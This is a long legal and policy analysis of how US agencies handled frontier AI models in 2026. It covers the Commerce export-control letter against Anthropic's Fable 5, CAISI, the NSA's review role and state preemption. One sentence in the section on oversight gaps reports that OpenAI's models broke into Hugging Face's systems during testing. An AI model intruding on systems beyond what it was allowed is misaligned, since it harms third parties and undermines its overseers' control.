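Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter from BIS, the export-control bureau. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these confidential letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Commerce had never before used one to keep a product from every foreign person.

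*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. According to the text on FindLaw, the secretary may impose these controls provisionally, for instance by telling a company that it needs a licence. Congress therefore clearly allowed Commerce to act by letter.

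However, the provision applies to technology that the government has identified under an earlier subsection. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* calls for an interagency process for this, including a public comment period. If the government did not identify Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through that process, the provision gives the letter little support. Commerce could reply that interim controls exist so that it does not have to wait, but the text seems to allow them only after the government has identified a technology.

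The same section requires the secretary to consider which countries already face US export restrictions, who is likely to use the technology, and what they are likely to use it for. A ban that treated Canada like China is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The other ground was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a regulation on foreign military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" of any item under its jurisdiction when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will get it. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little reason to expect applying to help.

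The rule fits part of the danger well. An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, might open a Fable account under a false name and use it to plan an attack. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the rule does not obviously cover a paralegal in Toronto. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic could not tell the paralegal from the officer, and that a worldwide ban was the only safe response. An officer willing to lie about being Russian could also lie about being foreign, which weakens this argument.

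Both grounds also require an export, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. Commerce could not restrict remote use of a model under either ground unless that use counts as one of these.

### A prompt from Canada

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or receives it orally or in writing.

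Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, shows how this would work for a real customer. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. Suppose one of them asks Fable 5 why a program is showing the wrong court date. The prompt goes to a server in the United States, where the model produces an answer, and the server sends a few lines of text back to Canada.

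Anthropic has not shipped the model, because its weights never left the server. The model's advice about a calendar did cross the border, but Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models, not for such advice. The deemed-export rule does not apply because the developer is outside the United States. She has not seen the weights or the source code either, and the answer tells her nothing useful about how to build Fable 5. On the ordinary reading of the rules, Anthropic has provided a service rather than exported the model.

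Commerce took much the same view of cloud software for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote access as an export if the customer received no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown. Companies have relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. The opinions concerned earlier kinds of software, and BIS could change its position, but a company that followed them could fairly expect BIS to announce the change before enforcing it.

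Other BIS rules support the same conclusion. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The essay also compares a model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read. Under BIS rules, showing a program's source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, but giving that person the object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Fable's users receive even less than object code, since they only get answers from the running program.

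The comparison with object code has limits. Sending object code abroad is still an export, because the rule about shipments covers any controlled item. Small changes to the Canadian example can therefore change the legal result:

| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Toronto | Yes, because the model itself leaves the country |
| A Canadian employee works directly with the weights in San Francisco | Probably a deemed export |
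| A developer in Canada gets help with a calendar program | Probably not an export of the model |
| A Canadian student in Boston gets help with an essay | Probably not, because the student sees no technology or source code |
| A customer in Canada gets instructions for building a cyber weapon | Possibly an export of the instructions |

Anthropic also sells Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of them ran the model in a foreign data center, the weights would have left the country and Commerce would have a much stronger case. Its case is also fairly strong where Anthropic's foreign employees handle the weights. But barring those employees could have prevented some of the people best able to fix the safeguards from doing so.

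In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take it as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. A court would give more weight to the existing definition of an export.

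### The best arguments for Commerce

Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument than calling the whole model an export. Under the regulations, "technology" can include information needed to develop or use another controlled item. If Mythos 5 gave a foreign customer detailed instructions for using controlled hacking software, the reply might be technology. Anthropic would then have sent technology abroad, just as if an employee had emailed the instructions.

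This argument could support controls on particular kinds of answers, but it does not explain why Anthropic would need a licence to help a Canadian with a court date. Lutnick's letter also did not identify any controlled item that the models could help someone make or use. Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards were so unreliable that any foreign customer might get dangerous information, a point the two sides disputed.

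Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses its answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied its models' abilities in this way. If enough queries can reproduce much of what makes a model valuable, keeping its weights on an American server protects it less than export law assumes.

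Distillation is a serious problem, but the risk depends on how much a customer uses the model and for what. A company that sends millions of automated queries might produce a useful imitation of Fable 5, while someone who sends 50 questions a day about court software cannot. The imitation would have its own weights, and making it would not give the company access to Fable 5's. The risk of distillation could justify limits on bulk access, or a licence for customers linked to particular laboratories, much more easily than a ban on every foreign person.

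The old export-control rules may fit AI badly. Tech Policy Press observes that they assume one party transfers an identifiable item to another, whereas a frontier model is a service that people can use continuously. A foreign military might care more about using a model than about owning a copy. This is a good reason for Congress to pass a law on remote access, but a weaker reason for Commerce to act as if that law already existed.

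Relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for sanctions, would have caused different problems. The act can cover services as well as goods, and US sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But it does not let officials restrict the exchange of "informational materials", and according to the Harvard essay, Fable's outputs arguably qualify.

One argument on Anthropic's side was also weak. Export rules exempt software that a company has published widely, and the Harvard essay suggests that Fable 5 might qualify. But Anthropic had never given the public a copy of the model. It would also be awkward for the company to argue both that customers did not receive the model when they used it and that it had already published the model to them.

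### Why no court decided the question

The public could not read Lutnick's letter for the first four days. Customers knew they had lost access but not which laws Commerce had relied on, so it was hard to judge whether they had a case. The letter had no end date and would stay in force until BIS sent another one.

The export statute makes a lawsuit difficult, because U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and court review. A similar exemption in an earlier export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable", according to a historical analysis from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. A company can still argue that officials plainly exceeded the statute, but that is hard to prove. A judge might think Anthropic had the better reading of "export" and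 still rule for Commerce because the government's reading was not plainly wrong. Anthropic also could not have won just by proving that Commerce had ignored its own advisory opinions without explanation.

A company that disobeyed a letter might get a fuller hearing if the government tried to fine it, because the exemption does not fully apply to civil penalties. Few companies would risk this, because the government could also bring criminal charges.

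Anthropic had a strong incentive to negotiate. It was losing sales every day, and a lawsuit could have taken months and hurt its talks with the officials who could restore access. Although Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's designation, it called this order "a misunderstanding" and later thanked the administration for its partnership. Negotiating worked commercially, since Fable 5 was back within three weeks, but it meant that the company best placed to challenge the letter never asked a court to decide whether it was legal.

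In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, to which Anthropic was not a party, Legion asked the federal district court in Washington to cancel the order and block its enforcement. It alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm because its Canadian developers could no longer do their work. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion also accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act.

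Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The withdrawal is understandable, since Legion's developers had their access back and a judge might have dismissed the case as moot. But it left the legal question open, and Commerce can now shut down a model again and end the order before a court rules.

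### What Congress asked

House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California and House Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), contained 12 questions, which they wanted answered by 26 June.

The members asked which laws Commerce was relying on, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether it had followed the process for identifying an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models could do what Fable 5 could, and whether Commerce had tested those models by the same standard. Several questions concerned fairness to Anthropic. The members asked when officials had first raised the problem, whether they had given the company a chance to fix it, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the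 order lifted.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licences, but Kessler said letters like this one do not need their formal approval. He may be right, but his answer leaves open whether the government had ever identified the models as an emerging technology, which section 4817 treats separately.

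Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked Kessler about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the decision came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's model-testing center.

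This makes CAISI's view of Fable 5 important. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, and CAISI may have judged them strong only after the letter. But if CAISI's assessment was the basis for recalling the model, Commerce should be able to say what CAISI had found by 12 June. Commerce could brief Congress in secret to protect any sensitive details.

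Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

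### Whether Commerce could do it again

Commerce has not given up its claim to this power. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order. That process is voluntary, but his answer gave companies a good reason to treat it as compulsory.

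The Anthropic case appears to be the only time Commerce has used such a letter against an AI model, though a letter to another company might stay secret. Officials handled GPT-5.6 with a request to OpenAI instead. Congress has not written the power into law, and the definition of an export on the BIS website does not mention remote use of AI. Kessler said in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases.

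Commerce could act more openly under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a control using ECCN 0Y521, a holding category in the export regulations. Developers could then check whether their models were covered before releasing them, and Commerce would find it harder to single out one company. But a published control would not settle whether remote use is an export, so Commerce would still need the Remote Access Security Act or a favorable court ruling to have clear authority over remote use by ordinary foreign customers.

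Until then, another developer could receive a letter late on a Friday and have to decide that evening whether to obey. It might have a good argument that it had exported nothing to its foreign customers. But to test that argument without obeying first, it would have to keep serving those customers and risk prosecution.

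## Which federal agency is in charge of frontier models?

No federal agency is in charge of frontier models. In 2026 the Commerce Department forced two models off the market, the Pentagon excluded a developer, White House offices asked OpenAI to limit a release, and the National Security Agency (NSA) took on the classified tests of cyber capability. In May, Commerce's testing center, CAISI, seemed like the natural place for a developer to have a new model tested. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its results.

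### CAISI's year

In early May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI could therefore test models from five major developers before release, but it had no power to delay a model that did badly. *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that CAISI's parent institute, NIST, updated in September 2026, describes NIST's work as research, testing, standards and guidelines, and promoting good practice.

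A month after the agreements, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's June executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among those who gave the instruction. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that AI policy was a "whole-of-government effort".

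Officials worried at the time that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a dangerous test, but a weak one for withholding every report. The pause has also outlasted its stated purpose, since agencies finished the order's voluntary framework in August and CAISI still wasn't publishing in November.

CAISI's leadership was just as unsettled. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months. NIST's head has been acting director since then. NIST also announced a separate platform in July for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), but that is different from deciding whether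 a model is safe to release.

In the autumn the center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

The more important change was in who the staff report to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The AP's article, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls the center "tiny" and puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Critics fear that officials could alter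 or bury its findings to please the industry. People outside the government could not easily check whether this had happened, because CAISI no longer publishes those findings.

The AP compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. CAISI can run something like a crash test on AI models, but it cannot set binding standards.

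### The NSA's growing part

Under the June order, the NSA's director sets the cyber threshold for covered frontier models. In late August, the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies had joined the voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. If the agency's test is flawed, no qualified outsider could notice. A developer with a harmless model could lose a month to an unnecessary review, or a dangerous model could escape review.

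The NSA may already be doing more than testing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei writes that in some ways this is "like a secret regulatory regime." According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their research on the mathematics behind encryption was advancing faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption that protects things like online banking, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

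VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". In July, the White House's position was that decisions about timing and scope rest entirely with the companies. If he is right, that is no longer true. But he does not name the models or explain how officials stopped them.

Two days later, the NSA responded to the reports about encryption research by saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it would not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow that research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA might have asked for a pause in one line of research without trying to slow AI in general.

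The encryption episode shows why developers take the NSA seriously. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency. A $10 million testing center with an acting director seems poorly suited to such a problem.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. An unpublished weakness in encryption is useful to a spy agency, so the NSA should not decide alone whether researchers may look for one or tell anyone about it. In this case it did issue a public warning and guidance for companies in early December, sooner than the developers expected. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect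 the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

### Who coordinates the agencies?

In June, which agency was in charge depended largely on personalities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the export-control letter and was discussing access to advanced models with other governments around the G7 summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not oversee AI testing, but Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safeguards to him. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together.

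Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, kept this group working together. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* says she was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, and describes an effort to fill the gap after she and others left.

Trump had tried to set up a more formal body on 4 October, when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and it was to report to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance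 and Bessent as members.

Clayton is a plausible coordinator because he oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. But The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump did not say what powers the group would have. The group can help officials agree, but Trump could not give it new legal authority over developers just by announcing the group. Michael's membership is also awkward for Anthropic, since he wrote the Pentagon's memo calling the company a supply-chain risk.

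The administration may not want a lead regulator. When the White House presented its accord with developers in September, Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### Where the agencies overlap

The Pentagon and the rest of the government disagreed about Anthropic for much of the year. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On 20 April DIGITIMES, a technology news service, reported in a headline that US security agencies were adopting Anthropic's Mythos model despite the designation. On 19 May government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could not rely on Anthropic. Axios reported the same day that the administration was working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats.

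These positions are only partly contradictory. An agency could use Mythos to look for flaws in its own software and have engineers check each finding, while the Army refused to depend on Claude in combat. But the government also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. If officials believed that, they should have been reluctant to let any agency use the company's most powerful model to inspect its computers.

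Export controls produced a different sort of overlap between agencies. On 2 June, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to build a review process for frontier models. On 12 June, before that process existed, Commerce took the most drastic step available by sending Anthropic its letter, without an interagency review.

The letter also shows that cooperating with one part of the government gives a developer little protection. Anthropic had worked for nearly two years with CAISI, which is part of the department that sent the letter.

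OpenAI dealt with even more officials over GPT-5.6, including Lutnick, Bessent, CAISI's testers and two White House offices. Having so many participants made it hard to tell whose approval mattered, though it did not cause a very long delay.

A developer's problem would be worse if the agencies gave different answers. Suppose a company finishes a model in March 2027 that is very good at finding software flaws, and the NSA examines it for 30 days and raises no objection. Commerce could still send an export-control letter on launch day, the Pentagon could exclude the company because its terms forbid some military uses, and CISA could tell civilian agencies to remove the product. Each would be applying a different law to a different question, so none would be overruling the NSA, and the company would have no single clearance that satisfied them all.

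Large developers can afford to keep lawyers and technical staff in Washington to manage this, but a smaller one might not know whom to call. Even well-connected companies have to keep rebuilding their contacts, because several officials who shaped AI policy in early 2026 had left by the end of the year.

### What no agency covers

No agency has a statutory duty to judge whether a frontier model is safe. The June order's benchmark measures only cyber capability. CAISI might find a biological danger in its own tests and warn the developer and other agencies, but it could not require a fix.

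Accidents during development are another gap in federal oversight. When OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, a White House official said Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Prosecutors could look for a crime, but no federal agency was responsible for finding out what went wrong and making OpenAI fix it, as accident investigators and regulators do after a plane crash. The September accord asks developers to police themselves, and the AP reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor them.

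Secrecy makes these gaps harder to measure. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found in August that many details of the new process were confidential. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

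### One lead agency or several?

One argument for spreading authority across agencies is that they already have the relevant expertise. The NSA understands codes and hacking, the Treasury knows which failures would hurt banks, and NIST knows how to write standards that companies can use. Rebuilding this expertise inside one new agency would be wasteful. Several agencies can also catch one another's mistakes, and a president who wanted to favor one developer would have to persuade more than one set of officials.

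That last argument is weaker than it looks, because dividing authority guards against favoritism only if a restriction needs more than one agency's agreement. In June, a letter from one secretary was enough to impose a restriction. Under the current arrangement, any of several officials can hurt a developer, and none can protect it from the others.

Supporters of a lead agency want developers to be able to submit their evidence once and get one answer. Courts would also have one record to review. If a judge asked today why GPT-5.6 was released when it was, the explanation might be scattered across two White House offices, two departments and a testing center. With a lead agency, Congress would also know whom to question if a dangerous model passed review.

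A bad decision by the lead agency would affect everyone, and neither of the two leading candidates is ready for the role. The NSA has the skills but works in secret, and its task under the order is limited to cyber capability. CAISI has agreements with the main developers and a tradition of public standards, but it lacks money, a permanent director and, increasingly, independence. The FRONTIER Act would give the job to a new under secretary at Commerce, who would have more power than CAISI but still work for the secretary.

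The Federation of American Scientists proposes a useful compromise in which federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess frontier models independently. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Although these centers don't depend on developers for money, they do depend on the government, and many already work for the agencies they would be checking. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

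On the evidence so far, giving one agency the final decision makes more sense than giving it all the testing. Other agencies could send it their findings by a deadline, and it would have to answer them in writing. This would keep the specialists involved and give the developer someone to appeal to. But the case for this arrangement rests on a handful of incidents, most of which outsiders know about through anonymous sources.

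Government records could settle much of the question. They should show which agencies tested each model that officials reviewed in 2026, what each agency found and how long its tests took. If CAISI found biological dangers that the NSA's cyber tests had missed, separate reviewers would be worth some delay. The case for a single lead would be much stronger if the agencies mostly repeated the same tests, or if a finished model was held up while officials argued over who could approve it. The records would also show whether anyone at Commerce had asked other agencies about the June letter and whether any agency had objected to it.

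## Does preemption leave a developer more or less exposed to executive pressure?

Preemption alone would leave a developer slightly more exposed to federal pressure, because it would remove a few things that help a company defend itself without replacing them. The difference is small because state law never gave developers much protection. California's SB 53 had been in force for two months when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and five months when Commerce sent its export-control letter, and it prevented neither action. A federal statute limiting what officials may do would help a developer much more, whether or not it displaced state law.

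### What state law cannot do

The Supremacy Clause prevents a state from reversing a valid federal contracting decision. A related doctrine, intergovernmental immunity, stops states from regulating the federal government directly or singling out its contractors for worse treatment.

By the reasoning of two Supreme Court decisions, California could not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude or forbid a defense contractor in San Diego to remove it. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), Arkansas had fined a company for building on an Air Force base without a state contractor's licence. The Court ruled for the company because the licence requirement would have let state officials second-guess the federal government's choice of builder. In 2022 the Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contract workers at a nuclear site to claim compensation for illness, because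 the law put the extra cost only on the federal government and its contractors.

California could not have kept Fable 5 online in June either. If legislators had ordered Anthropic to keep serving Californians, the order would have conflicted with a federal licence requirement that the company could not meet without checking every user's nationality. A court would have enforced the federal requirement if it was lawful. That depends on federal law, which a state statute can't change.

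States also have trouble suing the federal government on a developer's behalf. Since *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), a state generally cannot sue just to protect its residents from a federal law and needs an injury of its own. The procurement statute behind the surviving Pentagon exclusion is stricter. Hickey explains that it gives the right to petition the D.C. Circuit to a party that received notice of its exclusion. California could have filed a brief supporting Anthropic's petition, but it could not have filed its own petition.

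SB 53 would not have helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's demand either. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the company could not have told Defense Secretary Hegseth that California required it to keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### What a state can offer

State law can give a developer a published standard and a record of having met it. Federal officials do not have to accept that record as a defense, but it could make a weak accusation against the developer harder to sustain in court.

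Federal records helped Anthropic in a similar way in California. According to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration had cleared Claude in June 2025 for the highest levels of cloud security below classified work. The government then had to explain why a product it had approved so recently had become a threat. A developer with two years of state filings without a serious incident, or a clean audit in Illinois, could raise the same question. But repeated incident reports from a careless developer would give federal officials a better reason to act.

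A legal duty under state law can also help a developer refuse a request to relax its safety practices. Suppose a White House official asks a developer to skip testing whether a new model could help someone build biological weapons, so that a favored customer can have the model a week early. If the developer's published safety framework promises that test, the developer can reply that skipping it would break California law. This is easier than telling a powerful official that his idea is bad. The protection is limited, because the developer can rewrite its framework and the official could ask it to do so.

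### California's answer to the Pentagon

California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a state review of federal supply-chain-risk designations on 30 March 2026, four days after Judge Rita Lin first blocked the wider federal measures against Anthropic. *Executive Order N-5-26* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) directs the state's chief information security officer to examine each new designation. If the officer finds one improper, two state departments must issue guidance so that agencies can easily keep buying from the company.

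Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, reads this as an apparent reaction to the Anthropic case. But the Pentagon designated Anthropic 27 days before the order, so the required review does not clearly cover that designation. Newsday likewise describes the review as applying the next time the federal government designates a company. The security officer is allowed, but not required, to examine "other federal procurement changes", which could include the earlier designation. The review has no deadline (DLA Piper, 2026), and the order gives companies no right to enforce it.

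The review has limited effect because the Pentagon's exclusion never applied to state agencies, so California could already buy Claude. A state finding might reassure a cautious purchasing officer, but a state laboratory doing research for the Pentagon would still have to keep Claude out of that work.

California's larger gesture was commercial. On 29 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Newsom announced that state agencies, cities and counties could buy Claude at half price, with free training. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) calls Claude the first AI productivity tool available to every state agency.

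The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* described the moment as politically charged. Support from a prominent Democratic governor could have hurt Anthropic with an administration whose president had called it a "radical left, woke company". There is no sign that it did, since Commerce lifted the export controls the next day. But discounted subscriptions could hardly replace the revenue that Anthropic feared losing to the federal measures.

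The deal could have one legal benefit. If Commerce recalled another Claude model, a state agency that lost a tool it was paying for could claim an injury of its own, though the export statute would still limit court review.

Buying from a developer also makes a state a less independent overseer. California's emergency office, which receives incident reports under SB 53, is working with the Department of Technology to use Anthropic's Claude for cyber defense. That department also recommends updates to SB 53's definitions, offers Claude to other agencies through its purchasing portal, and employs the officer who would review a federal designation. A competitor of Anthropic could reasonably worry about favoritism, even if the department's staff would judge these matters fairly.

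California had an easier way to help Anthropic, by filing an amicus brief. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026), a survey of the outside briefs as of 23 March, lists former military leaders, free-speech groups, a federal employees' union and Catholic theologians, but no state.

### Three federal actions under four arrangements

The table compares what a developer would have in three situations like those of 2026. A "standard" is a published test that officials must apply. A "deadline" is a date by which someone must act or the restriction ends. An "ally" is someone other than the developer who could bring a case, not just file a brief.

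The first column assumes that the Pentagon uses section 4713, a procurement law. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's use of that law. The ceiling resembles the White House's March framework, the floor adds federal safety duties, and the last row follows the FRONTIER Act.

| | Exclusion from defense contracts | Export-control letter | Informal request to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's law | Standard: yes, but very broad. Forum: D.C. Circuit. Deadline: 60 days to petition, none for a ruling. Ally: none. | Standard: none for AI models. Forum: federal court, for narrow claims. Deadline: none. Ally: customers, possibly including states. | Standard: none published. Forum: only if the request amounts to a threat. Deadline: none that binds officials. Ally: none. |
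| Ceiling with no federal duties | Standard: yes, but very broad. Forum: D.C. Circuit. Deadline: 60 days to petition. Ally: none. | Standard: none. Forum: federal court, for narrow claims. Deadline: none. Ally: customers, possibly including states. | Standard: none, and no state duty to cite in reply. Forum: only for a threat. Deadline: none. Ally: none. |
| Federal floor | Standard: yes, but very broad. Forum: D.C. Circuit. Deadline: 60 days to petition. Ally: none. | Standard: federal safety rules exist, but Commerce need not apply them. Forum: federal court, for narrow claims. Deadline: none. Ally: customers, possibly including states. | Standard: none for the request, but federal and state duties to cite in reply. Forum: only for a threat. Deadline: none. Ally: none. |
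| Federal statute with a blocking power and court review | If the Pentagon is protecting its own systems, all four as today. If it is trying to prevent a catastrophe, it may not use this power. | If the reason is catastrophic risk, Commerce must use the blocking power. Standard: imminent catastrophic risk. Forum: federal court, normally after a final order. Deadline: 45 days, then 90 at a time. Ally: none clearly. For other reasons, all four as today. | Standard: none for the request, but a known test if officials want to compel. Forum: only for a threat. Deadline: none unless officials issue an order. Ally: none. |

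A ceiling with no federal duties leaves the developer with almost the same protection from executive pressure as it has now, except that it can no longer cite state duties and records. A floor adds federal duties that the developer can cite, but no new way to challenge the executive in court. The blocking statute makes a real difference to export-control letters and much less to the other two actions.

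None of the four arrangements would clearly have protected Anthropic from the Pentagon. Congress would need to pass a separate law for that, and Democrats began preparing one within days of the dispute. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reports that they were working on a measure to stop federal agencies from punishing AI companies over disputes, and that Representative Sam Liccardo planned to amend the Defense Production Act. A ban on punishment would help only a company that could prove officials meant to punish it, and the two courts that heard Anthropic's cases judged the officials' motives differently.

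Informal requests are the hardest to control by statute, because officials can always call a developer. The Constitution sets an outer limit. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors notices about titles it considered objectionable, and police officers followed up. The Supreme Court treated this as unlawful censorship. A developer could make the same argument if officials threatened it over a release, but it would have to prove the threat and persuade a court that releasing a model is protected speech. OpenAI would have struggled to prove a threat over GPT-5.6. Officials had just shut down a competitor's models, but no one has reported that they threatened to do the same to OpenAI.

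### Would preemption remove a counterweight?

People who see the states as a counterweight think preemption would leave a developer dealing only with federal officials. Their best argument is that state reporting keeps people outside Washington informed. California receives regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally. If federal officials quietly asked a company to hold back such a model, California officials would at least know something about it.

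But California cannot publish those summaries freely, and most of what a state can do for a developer does not depend on its frontier law. If SB 53 were preempted, California could still buy the developer's products or file a brief supporting it in court. The White House framework would not restrict states' own purchasing, and the FRONTIER Act would not preempt general state laws. The developer would lose the public standard and the state's record of its conduct, which are useful but have not yet stopped any federal action.

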